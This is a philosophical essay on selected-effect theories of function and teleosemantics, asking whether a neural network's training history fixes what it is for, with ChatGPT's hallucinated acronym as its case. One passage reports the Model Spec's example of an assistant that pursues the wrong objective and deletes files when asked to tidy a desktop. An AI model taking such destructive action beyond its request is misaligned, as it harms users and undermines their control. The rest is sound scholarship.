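# Selected-effect functions and whether training history fixes what a neural network is for

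## What it means to say that a thing is for something

The function of a thing is what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and a heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, which is why doctors call it a defective heart. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about which facts make such statements true. On one influential account, the selected-effect theory, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier things of its kind. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, also have a history that shaped them, namely their training. It is an open question whether that history gives a network functions and therefore makes it capable of malfunctioning.

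In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, what "PGGB" stands for. OpenAI's ChatGPT replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". The other two models gave quite different answers, and all three were wrong. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. ChatGPT's answer alone raises the question of whether anything in the model has gone wrong.

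A false answer from ChatGPT does not by itself show that the model has failed, because failure depends on what the model is for. A barometer in perfect order will sometimes fall before a dry day. Whether it has then failed depends on whether it is for measuring air pressure or for predicting rain. ChatGPT's answer can be judged by either of two standards. One is the training objective, the quantity that the training procedure lowered or raised. The other is developer intent, what the makers mean the model to do, as shown by their decisions and published specifications.

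ChatGPT's answer is easy to judge by developer intent. As Kalai and colleagues note, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, so ChatGPT's wrong answer was the worst option it had. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI publishes its intentions partly to help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and it treats it as a serious bug when training teaches a model something that conflicts with those intentions.

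The answer is less obvious if we judge by the training objective. Most language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which fits its training text well will still generate falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if every sentence in the text is true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from this first training should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, but it should make few errors on capital cities, which recur constantly. A model can therefore do as well at prediction as its text allows and still invent birthdays, so by this standard the invention looks much more like the barometer's dry day than like a broken spring. One could insist that each falsehood still falls short of the objective because a perfect predictor would make no such errors,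 but that predictor would need unlimited true text, which no real model has.

A neural network has a designer with intentions and also a formative history, which the designer started but did not control in detail. The intentions and the history can support different answers about what the network is for. Hearts don't present this difficulty, because nobody designed them. A laptop's trackpad doesn't present it either. Its function is to move the cursor, and by this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, we might mean only that its designer or user intended it to do so.

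### Three demands on a theory of function

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, sets out three demands that philosophers usually make of a notion of function.

A theory of function must distinguish a thing's functions from its accidental benefits. My nose helps me breathe and holds up my glasses, but only helping me breathe is one of its functions, and a good theory should explain why. Zebra stripes may deter biting flies, and they entertain tourists, but only deterring flies is a candidate for what the stripes are for. ChatGPT's invented acronym may amuse people who read about it, but a good theory would not count amusement as a function of the model for that reason.

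A theory must also show how a thing's function can explain why the thing is there. When biologists proposed that a function of zebra stripes is to ward off biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes rather than a single colour. But a zebra's stripes deter flies only once the zebra has them, so the explanation seems to require an effect to produce its own cause. A theory must remove this appearance. For artefacts, it can appeal to a designer's foresight, but in biology there is no such foresight. Garson concedes that biologists do not always use "function" in this "why-it-is-there" sense, but holds that we should take it seriously when they do.

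Finally, a theory of function must allow an item to have a function that it cannot perform. A broken arm cannot do what arms are for, but it still has that function. If a thing's function were just what it can do now, the broken arm would have lost its function, and we could not say that it was failing to perform it.

Philosophers call functions "normative" because a thing can fail to perform its function. The word is unfortunate, since it suggests praise and blame. Garson says that his use of it has nothing to do with values or ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin but cannot secrete any. It adds that these norms are descriptive, so a statement of function alone does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do. The hooks on a tapeworm's head are for gripping the wall of the gut, and a worm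 with defective hooks is malfunctioning, even though the defect is good for the host. Similarly, someone who trained a model to write fraudulent letters might properly complain of a malfunction when it wrote honest ones. And if ChatGPT's acronym turns out not to be a malfunction, it does not follow that the acronym was harmless or that OpenAI should change nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) describes the three demands as canonical in the present debate but not universally accepted. The philosopher Robert Cummins is a well-known opponent of the demand for malfunction. For Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system containing it. A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, may circulate too little blood to sustain life. On his view, that heart lacks the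 function rather than failing to perform it. Anyone who sides with Cummins will have to say that nothing malfunctions, including ChatGPT, though the model may lack a capacity that its makers wanted it to have.

Garson offers his theory for biology and says that failing to capture the functions of artefacts would not count against it. A neural network is ordinarily considered an artefact, so extending the theory to networks needs an argument, which has to start from how networks come about.

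### How a language model comes about

A neural network is a very long calculation. The computer takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, where the steps repeat. The multipliers are called weights, and the model DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. They stay fixed from one question to the next, and they hold whatever the network has learned.

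A language model takes in numbers that stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the program usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This is why the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

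A neural network's weights start as random numbers and are changed by training; nobody writes them by hand. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the output missed. In next-token prediction the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the network was certain of the right token, about 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many times with more text.

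Truth plays no part in that procedure. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to whichever word follows "the capital of Australia is" in the text, whether that word is "Canberra" or "Sydney".

Developers use the term pre-training for this kind of prediction over an enormous body of text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a mismatch between pre-training and later use. During pre-training the network predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, but when it answers a question it continues from its own earlier output, so one early mistake can lead to others.

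A pre-trained model continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers next fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, often with the same kind of loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores can come from people, usually through a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. They can also come from another AI system or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether code runs correctly.

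These later stages can reduce hallucination or encourage it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that feedback from people and from AI systems reduces hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories. Yet *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cautions that reward models can be imperfect proxies for truthfulness, and training against them may favour answers that merely sound right. The scoring rule also affects whether guessing is worthwhile. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above one half.

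ChatGPT has no single training objective. Its training lowered a prediction loss at one stage and raised a reward at another, so anyone who judges the PGGB answer by a training objective needs to say which one.

### The whole, the part and the goal

"What is it for?" can also be asked about the whole model or about some part inside it. Or it may mean what goal, if any, the model itself pursues, though strictly that is not a question about function. People easily confuse these three questions, and their answers may differ.

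A part can do what it is for without the whole doing well. An immune system that attacks a transplanted kidney is doing what immune systems are for, and the patient may die of it. A body can also do well with a defective part, such as one bad kidney when the other is healthy. Neural networks have parts too, although we cannot identify them just by looking. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a tool that picks out recurring patterns of activity inside a network, and found patterns that mark whether the model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found something related in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, patterns for known entities in that model suppress its default refusal to answer.

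Suppose that ChatGPT has a similar arrangement, and that the letters PGGB set off the patterns for known entities when they should not have. Then we would have a fairly specific place to look for a fault, and the fault would be in one part of ChatGPT, whatever one thinks about the whole. But experiments of this sort establish what a pattern does in the network now. To claim that the pattern is *for* recognising familiar names, as the nose is for breathing and not for holding up glasses, we also need a theory of function.

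A thing's goal is what it pursues, and a thing can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. When a thing does have a goal, it may not match what the thing is there for. The handlers of an airport dog want it to find explosives, while the dog may only want the rubber ball it gets for finding them. As long as the dog reliably gets the ball after a find, the handlers may not notice the difference. OpenAI deliberately makes a similar distinction. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions in an order of authority. The company also acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists among its risks an assistant that pursues the wrong objective,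 such as one that starts deleting things when a user asks it to clean up the desktop.

People disagree about whether language models have goals in any serious sense, and in describing hallucination it is easy to assume unintentionally that they do. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who guess at hard exam questions instead of admitting that they are unsure. The comparison is fair as a point about scoring, since the same arithmetic favours guessing in both cases. But the student guesses because she wants the marks, whereas a model can guess without wanting anything, provided that training, or the choice of one model over another, favoured guessing.

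## Function as the effect for which a thing was selected

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a short formula for what people mean when they give a thing's function. According to Wright, the function of X is Z if and only if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts circulate blood and also make a thumping sound. Both effects result from there being hearts, so both meet condition 2. But hearts are there because they circulate blood, not because they thump, so only circulation meets condition 1. Wright wanted the formula to fit both artefacts and organisms, and to be acceptable to both creationist and Darwinian biologists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore meant "does" to be tenseless, so that X might be there because of something it did, does or will do. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus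 Without Unity*, credits Wright with reorienting the debate and regards much of the later literature as refining his idea, including some work by writers who deny this.

The idea needed refining because of counterexamples. The best known, from Boorse's *Wright on Functions* (1976), concerns a leak in a hose that carries a poisonous gas. A scientist who would have mended the leak breathes the gas and falls unconscious, so the leak persists. The leak is there because it knocks out the scientist, and knocking him out is a consequence of its being there. By Wright's formula, then, knocking him out is the leak's function, which hardly anyone would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. By the formula, the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright conceded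 the point in 2010 and added that the effect must be some kind of "virtue", which for the products of natural selection means an adaptive effect.

The formula also has trouble with defects. If a heart cannot pump, circulation is not a consequence of its being there, so the heart does not meet condition 2 and apparently has no function that it could be failing to perform. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects to Wright's "because". Wright denied that "because X does Z" just means "because things like X have done Z in the past", but Millikan complains that he never explained how a truth about what X does now could cause X to be there now.

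Most of Wright's successors dealt with these faults by saying which kind of history counts. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation from the University of Pittsburgh, says that an effect can help to explain an item's presence if something selected the item from a variety of options for having that effect. Boorse's leak merely prevented its own removal. It did not win out over other leaks, and it does not descend from earlier leaks that knocked out earlier scientists. Hearts, however, do have a history of selection. Some ancestral animals had hearts that pumped blood a little better than others did, those animals left more offspring, and hearts like theirs spread. The pumping of earlier hearts explains the presence of later ones, so no effect has to come before its cause. This also means that a present heart can have the function of pumping even if it cannot pump.

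This repair depends heavily on what counts as "selection". If a hundred hoses are leaking, and some of the leaks knock out the people sent to mend them while the others get mended, then after a month only the dangerous leaks remain. They remain because of what they do, although no leak has copied another. Whether this is the right sort of selection matters little for hearts, which come about through copying, but it matters a great deal for things that don't.

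### Cummins and the causal role

Wright's formula assumes that scientists state a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected this assumption. Earlier philosophers had tried to deduce the presence of the heart from the fact that blood circulates. Cummins pointed out that an artificial pump circulates blood too, so one can deduce at most that the animal contains something that circulates blood. Even a valid deduction would not explain why the heart is there. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Explaining why a structure is there requires citing its causes, and Cummins held that what a heart does is not among the causes of the heart.

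Cummins made an exception for artefacts, whose functions can help explain why they are there. Somebody put an upright pointer on a sundial because its shadow tells the time. Even here, he thought, the cause is at most the maker's belief about what the pointer would do. Suppose the "sundial" turns out to be a lump of masonry that fell on a mosaic when the building collapsed. Local people may have told the time by it for centuries, and Cummins is willing to say that telling the time is its function, but that function doesn't explain why the masonry is there.

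A selected-effect theorist can accept almost all of this. No heart came into being because of its own pumping, but the pumping of earlier hearts kept animals alive to breed, and so helped cause the hearts that exist now.

Cummins proposed that functions explain what the containing system can do. In Millikan's summary, scientists break down a complicated capacity of a system into simpler capacities of its parts, which combine as in a flow chart to produce the complicated one. A part's contribution is its causal-role function. An experimenter can discover such functions without knowing the system's history. Ratti and Germain, in *A Relic of Design*, interpret the history of physiology as a series of such decompositions, from organs to tissues to cells to large molecules. Experiments that find patterns in a language model that suppress its refusal to answer also identify causal-role functions,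 and their findings hold whether or not any selection took place in training.

Causal-role accounts of function face two familiar complaints. The first is that a thing can have a causal role without having a purpose. Clouds contribute to the water cycle by making rain, so rain-making is their function in that system, but clouds are not for anything. Millikan thinks Cummins has given a good account of what it is for a thing to function *as* something, but that having a purpose is a different matter. Her other complaint is that his account does not handle defects well. It requires whatever functions as a pump to be capable of pumping, but a can opener that cannot open a can is still a can opener. Cummins could reply that the broken opener lacks a capacity that other openers have. He would then need to say which things it should be compared with, and why it belongs with them rather than with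 paperweights.

### Millikan's proper functions

Ruth Millikan gave the most elaborate selected-effect theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Her definition of "proper function" takes up two chapters and has several parts that build on one another.

Millikan's account starts from copying, which she calls reproduction. Roughly, B is a reproduction of A if B resembles A in some respect because the two are causally connected, so that if A had been different in that respect, B would have been different to match. A photocopy is a reproduction of the original page in this sense, but two pebbles that happen to look alike are not reproductions of each other.

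Millikan calls a group of items linked by copying a reproductively established family. Genes form such families directly, but hearts do not, because cells copy the genes that build a heart rather than the heart itself. Millikan therefore allows higher-order families, whose members come from producers that have the function of making things of that sort. A malformed heart can still belong to the family of hearts if the mechanism that built it had the function of building hearts and worked in roughly the usual way.

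An item has a *direct* proper function if it belongs to such a family and its ancestors' performance of that function helps to explain why the item exists. This covers hearts but not new things, for which Millikan introduced *derived* proper functions. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains these with two of Millikan's examples. Suppose the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something of a shade that none of its ancestors ever met, the mechanism has the function of producing that shade, although it has never done so before. Similarly, the mechanism that produces a honeybee's dance has the function of producing one that corresponds to the place where the bee found nectar, and thereby of sending other bees there.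 When the nectar lies to the south-east, the resulting dance has the function of sending bees south-east. It gets this function from the mechanism that produced it, and would have it even if no bee had ever danced in quite that way.

A faulty product can still have a derived function. If the bee's mechanism misfires and produces a dance that points north, the dance still has the function of sending bees to the nectar, but it will fail. Similarly, a can opener designed on an entirely new principle has the function of opening cans even if it doesn't work. It resembles no earlier can opener, but its maker was trying to make one, and Millikan holds that intentions have proper functions that match their contents. Her definition therefore covers artefacts through their makers' intentions.

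Claims about what things do carry an unstated condition. A desk lamp gives light when someone presses the switch, but not when it is unplugged or under water, so one might say that it gives light under normal conditions. Millikan concludes that the normal conditions for mice are the ones mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive. She rejects average conditions because, if we threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode. She rejects the best conditions because a mouse would do best in a world without cats. We also can't define normal conditions as those under which a thing works properly, since working properly is what we set out to explain.

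She calls these historical conditions Normal conditions, with a capital N, and they may be uncommon. Some birds put on a display that draws predators away from the nest. Perhaps most of these displays fail, but the behavior could still have spread because it sometimes worked, and its Normal conditions are the ones in which it did. Normal conditions also help us tell a defective item from one in the wrong surroundings. For example, a heart in a dish of salt water can be healthy even though it circulates no blood.

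### What biologists mean, and how far back to look

Millikan did not offer her definition as an account of what the word "function" means to those who use it. She regarded the search for such accounts as hopeless, and compared her definition to the chemist's statement that water is H2O. Karen Neander defended a very similar theory as a piece of conceptual analysis. In her definition of 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the proper function of a part of an organism is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype. (Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes, including the copies that relatives carry.)

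An obvious objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart does some two centuries before Darwin, so he can hardly have meant anything about natural selection. This is no more a problem for Millikan than the fact that people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry. Neander needed a different answer. Her analysis rests on how biologists use the term, made precise by the theory behind their work, so what Harvey had in mind in the seventeenth century does not count against it. Nor must Harvey have been merely lucky, as some critics claim, if he found the heart's proper function by looking at present hearts. When an organ is as complicated as the heart, its present use is good evidence of what selection favoured it for, and one can read that evidence correctly without knowing why it is good.

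It is doubtful that present-day biologists speak of functions as Neander supposed. Garson notes that some philosophers reject selected-effect theories because evolutionary biologists do not generally mention selection history when they assign functions. Ratti and Germain put more weight on physiology, which Neander called the main field in which the notion is used. They describe a mutation that slightly raises the risk of disease in old age, after its bearers have had their children. Selection does not act against the mutation, yet a physiologist would call it a loss of function. They also consider flat feet, which used to exempt men from military service and may therefore have helped them to survive and have children. If so, selection favoured flat feet for keeping men out of the army, but physiologists would not call that their function.

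The case of flat feet is a weak objection, since two or three generations of exemptions may not have amounted to much selection. The mutation is harder to dismiss. Neander's best answer, judging from Ratti and Germain's report of her later work, is that physiologists cannot describe every individual, so they describe a normal system, in which each part can do what selection favoured it for. On this account, "normal" depends on the history of selection, even if the physiologist never mentions it. But the theory then becomes a claim about what physiologists ought to have in mind, and is less clearly an analysis of what they do mean.

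Neander's definition also needs a time limit. Emus have vestigial wings, inherited from remote ancestors whose forelimbs were selected for helping them fly. Without a time limit, the wings would still have the function of flight, and every emu's wings would be malfunctioning. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed in 1994 that a trait's functions are the powers that explain its *recent* maintenance under natural selection. The emu's wings then no longer have the function of flight, and neither do a penguin's flippers, though they may well have acquired other functions. Selection can maintain a trait without having changed it recently, as long as harmful mutations keep arising and selection removes them.

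If a trait's function depends on recent selection, the theory needs a standard for what counts as recent. Paul Griffiths suggested a period long enough for the trait to have begun to degenerate if it had contributed nothing. But if no mutations arise for a time, there is no variation and hence no selection, and all functions would seem to lapse. Peter Schwartz proposed that in such a period a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. This is sensible, but it makes function depend partly on present usefulness, which the theory was meant to avoid.

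Ratti and Germain object that the modern-history view fails to explain what functions should explain. A penguin's flippers have their shape partly because its ancestors had wings, and an explanation that cites only recent selection for swimming leaves this out. But if we count a trait's whole past, it may have functions it no longer performs. The objection holds against the claim that a function explains why a trait first arose, but has less force against the more modest claim that a function explains why the trait is still there, which is all Godfrey-Smith's version needs.

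### Does malfunction require a history?

Millikan and Neander both appeal to malfunction as a main reason for looking to the past. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Some things have functions that they cannot now perform.
2. If functions depended only on a thing's present capacities, there would be no such things.
3. So functions depend on something other than a thing's present capacities.
4. A history of selection is the only thing that will do.

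Cummins would reject premise 1. Anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2 must accept 3. But 4 does not follow from 3, and to establish 4 we have to rule out the alternatives one by one.

Millikan argues that resemblance to working hearts is not what makes a defective heart a heart, since a piece of driftwood is not an oar, however closely it resembles one. She also rejects the proposal that a thing's function is whatever typical things of its kind can do, because a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. This reply is weaker than it looks, since a display that fails may still be capable of succeeding, and the proposal is about capacities. A better counterexample would be an infection that blinded every member of a species. No typical eye in that species could then see, but we would still say that the eyes were for seeing and that all of them had stopped working. One could rescue the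 proposal by counting the eyes of earlier generations as well, but that would make function depend on history, though not yet on selection.

Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that selection does not yield malfunctions either. Selection favoured hearts that could pump over those that could not, so the selected type includes only hearts that can pump. If a heart has the function of pumping only by belonging to that type, then a heart that cannot pump lacks the function and so cannot malfunction. Selected-effect theorists would then be no better able than Cummins to account for malfunction.

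The natural reply is that an item's type depends on its descent. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg set out a procedure for assigning types by descent, originally to answer the charge that the theory defines types by functions and functions by types. One first traces the item's lineage, the chain of ancestors and descendants connected by inheritance, and then divides it wherever selection for a given effect began or ended. An item has the function of producing an effect if it falls in a stretch where there was selection for that effect. The item need not be able to produce the effect, so a defective heart falls in the same stretch as the healthy hearts around it. Millikan would reply similarly, but would point to the mechanism that built the heart.

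This does answer Davies, since it is consistent to say that selection favoured only the hearts that pumped and that their defective descendants inherit the function. But the reply relies on descent to classify the defective heart as a heart, and Cummins could rely on descent too. He could say that a defective heart lacks a capacity that most of its lineage has had. Selection adds a reason to pick out pumping, rather than thumping or being red, as the thing that a heart ought to be able to do. That is still a substantial contribution, though a smaller one than in the original argument. Descent also leaves some hard cases. Millikan admits that there are borderline cases when the producer itself has partly failed, and a shapeless lump of muscle where the heart should be is presumably one of them.

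### What selection can explain

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, raise four further objections. Two of them apply only to what they call "bare" versions of the theory, on which a trait has a function merely because organisms have passed it on along with its effects. Parents pass on the redness of heart muscle as reliably as its pumping, so a bare theory provides no way to distinguish the two. But few people hold a bare theory, and if a function is what selection favoured a trait *for*, redness doesn't qualify, because it made no difference to who survived.

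Their other objections apply to every version of the theory. They argue that natural selection does no physical work. It only filters traits, like a sieve, while organisms do all the work of staying alive and producing the surplus of variants to be filtered. Selection therefore presupposes functioning traits and cannot be what makes them functional. They also argue that if each heart owes its function to the function of an earlier heart, the result is a regress that never reaches a source.

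The point about work is true, but selected-effect theorists can accept it, because their theory identifies a heart's function by referring to the pumping that earlier hearts did. The regress would be a more serious objection if the theory required earlier hearts to have had the function of pumping, but it requires only that they had this effect. The first organ that pushed fluid around a body did not yet have the function of doing so, and its descendants acquired that function once selection had favoured them for it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon may reply that the first organ was already doing its owner good, and that this is what "function" ought to mean. That is a different theory, on which a function is work that an organism currently does to maintain itself.

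Another worry is that the theory draws too sharp a boundary between having a function and lacking one. Ratti and Germain imagine two new variants with exactly the same effects, both of which become more common, one in a large population and the other in a small one. In the small population, we cannot distinguish the increase from drift, which is change through chance alone. It seems odd that one variant should have a function and the other not. John Matthewson concludes that proper function comes in degrees because selection does. This seems reasonable, and not a serious problem for the theory. But it means that "Was this selection?" may not have a yes-or-no answer, and then neither will "Is this a malfunction?", even when we know exactly what the item can and cannot do.

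Ratti and Germain would rather stop using the word "function" in biology. Their example is a gene variant that lightens the skin and spread through European populations, most likely because it helped people make vitamin D where there was little sun. They say this explanation is complete, and that calling vitamin D production the gene's function adds only false suggestions, such as that people without the variant are defective. They may be right about that gene. But the facts about selection remain without the word, so we can still ask whether an item does what earlier items of its kind spread by doing. Dropping the word does not settle whether an item that doesn't do this should count as failing.

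### Artificial systems

Neander's method is little help in determining whether a trained network has functions. It relies on how biologists talk about organisms, and they developed that usage without considering networks. Engineers often say that a program has malfunctioned, but they usually mean that it did not do what somebody wanted, so their usage doesn't show whether training confers functions in the way that evolution does.

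Millikan's method is more promising, because it makes the answer depend on what networks are like. In 1989 she could claim that nothing in the actual world is as intricate and apparently purposeful as a living body without having the right sort of history. Sophistication was therefore a sure sign of proper functions, as the reddening of litmus paper is a sign of acidity. She accepted that an accidental duplicate of a person would have no functions at all. But we cannot simply apply this test to a new kind of thing such as a neural network, because its sophistication shows only that it did not come about by accident, not that its history contains the copying and selection that direct proper functions require.

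However, her definition also allows a network to have functions without selection in training. If its makers intended it to answer questions truthfully, then doing so is its derived proper function, just as a new can opener that does not work still has the function of opening cans. If training did involve selection, the network or its parts may also have direct proper functions, and the definition does not guarantee that these will agree with the derived ones.

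For a feature of a network to have a selected-effect function, it must have had predecessors of the same kind that had the relevant effects, and some process must have favoured those predecessors over rivals because of those effects. Boorse's hose shows that it is not enough for the feature to persist because of its effects. Nobody can establish this history by examining the finished network, just as Harvey could not have discovered natural selection by dissecting a heart. One has to examine the training and ask what in it, if anything, corresponds to those predecessors.

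## From function to meaning, and the problem of what exactly was selected

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to explain how a belief can be false in terms of how something with a function, such as a heart, can fail to perform it. On these theories, what a state of an animal's brain represents depends on functions, usually selected-effect functions. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed the first versions in the 1980s, long before anyone applied them to language models. Jerry Fodor also devised one, but he soon gave it up and became one of the approach's most persistent critics.

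Any theory of representation has to allow for mistakes. Suppose I see some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper has caused the brain state that usually occurs when I see a cat, which we can call CAT. The simplest causal theory is that CAT represents whatever causes it. But then CAT represents the paper too, and I have made no mistake. CAT would mean "cat or crumpled paper or anything else that I take for a cat". Fodor called this the disjunction problem. We can't solve it by saying that a state represents its most frequent cause, because an animal that startles at every rustle may be wrong about predators far more often than it is right.

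Dretske began from a stricter relation, which he called indicating. Roughly, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Because C must obtain, nothing can indicate it falsely. But something can have the *function* of indicating C and fail to do so. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. If representing C is having the function of indicating C, then a state can misrepresent C.

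The explanation of error is widely thought to be the theory's main attraction. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts it as an advantage over other naturalistic theories of meaning, and Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe a representational error as some trait's failure to perform its biological function. But they do not all agree about which trait and which function are involved, and the disagreement affects what counts as an error.

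### What the frog's signal means

When a small dark thing moves across a frog's visual field, a signal occurs in the frog's brain and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild these things are often flies, so the frog gets a meal. But the frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. If the signal means that there is food at a certain place, it was false when the pellet went by. If it means only that something small, dark and moving is there, it was true, even though the pellet wasn't food.

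Millikan's theory implies that the signal was false. She distinguishes the producer of a signal, here the frog's visual system, from its consumer, the mechanism that launches the tongue. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog. The signal's meaning depends on what it had to correspond to for such mechanisms to feed frogs in the usual way on the past occasions that led to their being preserved. Food had to be present where the signal located it. Millikan calls this a Normal condition for the consumer's performance of its function, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. *Teleosemantics* (2016) similarly holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines the call's truth conditions.

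Millikan's approach has two advantages. It allows signals to be unreliable, provided that they corresponded to food often enough for frogs to benefit. It also explains why the signal is about something in the pond rather than the light entering the frog's eye, since light does not nourish frogs. The approach might seem to make oxygen and gravity part of the signal's meaning, because frogs also needed them to benefit. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that only conditions specific to a signal belong to its meaning, and oxygen and gravity are present whether or not the signal occurs.

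It is harder to stop the meaning from becoming too specific. Ancestral frogs did not benefit from catching a fly that carried a fatal infection, or from catching a healthy fly when a crow was beside it, so the signal might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the producer must also be able to detect what the signal represents, and that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections and crows. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports Manolo Martínez's argument that producers generally can detect such specific conditions in the relevant sense of "detect", which, if correct, defeats Millikan's reply.

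Karen Neander instead bases the signal's content on the system that produces it. A frog's visual system responds to certain visible features but not to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for detecting nutritional value. Selection favoured its disposition to produce the signal in response to small, dark, moving things, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made no error. Frogs can still misrepresent on this view. A frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its signal is then false.

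Neander has two main reasons for preferring this answer. First, a frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so it seems odd to say that it has made an error. Second, her answer fits the science of vision, in which brains generally represent a thing's surface features before anything deeper. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that Neander restricts her theory to low-level, non-conceptual cognition, so it need not extend to a person's thoughts about food.

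Neander's theory risks placing meanings too close to the animal, whereas Millikan's risks making them too specific. The frog's visual system responds to a fly by responding to a pattern of light on the retina, so Neander needs to explain why the signal doesn't represent the pattern. She adds the condition that the signal represents the object if selection favoured the system for responding to both the light and the object, and favoured its responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object. Some critics doubt that this condition is consistent with her basic idea, and others think it gives the wrong results in some cases.

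Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about a frog's life and still count its errors differently. Suppose a healthy frog snaps a hundred times at small, dark, moving things, and sixty of them are food. By Neander's standard its signal was true every time, but by Millikan's it was false forty times. According to Martínez, Neander's meaning maximizes the probability that the signal is true when it occurs, while Millikan's maximizes the value of a true signal to the frog. It is hard to see why either quantity should determine what the signal means.

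The forty false signals also show that, for Millikan, an error need not involve a defect. Nothing was wrong with the frog's eye or tongue, but the mechanism that launches the tongue failed to perform its function because conditions were not Normal, much as a healthy heart in a dish fails to circulate blood. So when teleosemanticists derive misrepresentation from malfunction, "malfunction" has to cover any failure to perform a function, even when nothing is defective.

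### Dretske and learning

Dretske saw that functions alone might not settle the matter. His example was a marine bacterium that does badly in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which takes it down into sediment where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacterium, it swims up and dies. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske could find nothing in the bacterium's history to decide between these descriptions, because its ancestors avoided oxygen by following the field.

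Adding another sense would not make the meaning determinate. A bacterium that could also detect darkness might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and the same problem would arise for any fixed list of cues. In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed that only a creature that can learn has states with determinate meanings. Conditioning can give a state control over behaviour because of the information it carries about some condition, and can go on linking new cues to the same state. If there is no limit to the cues the creature could learn to use, no fixed list of cues can be the state's meaning, which leaves the condition that they are all evidence for.

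The frog's signal is presumably hard-wired. It would therefore have no determinate meaning by Dretske's 1986 standard, and there would be no answer to whether the frog was wrong about the pellet. This standard seems too strong as a general rule, since it would deny determinate meaning to everything animals perceive without having learned to. Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement, but he still held that a state's meaning can explain what an animal does only if the state has a history of learning.

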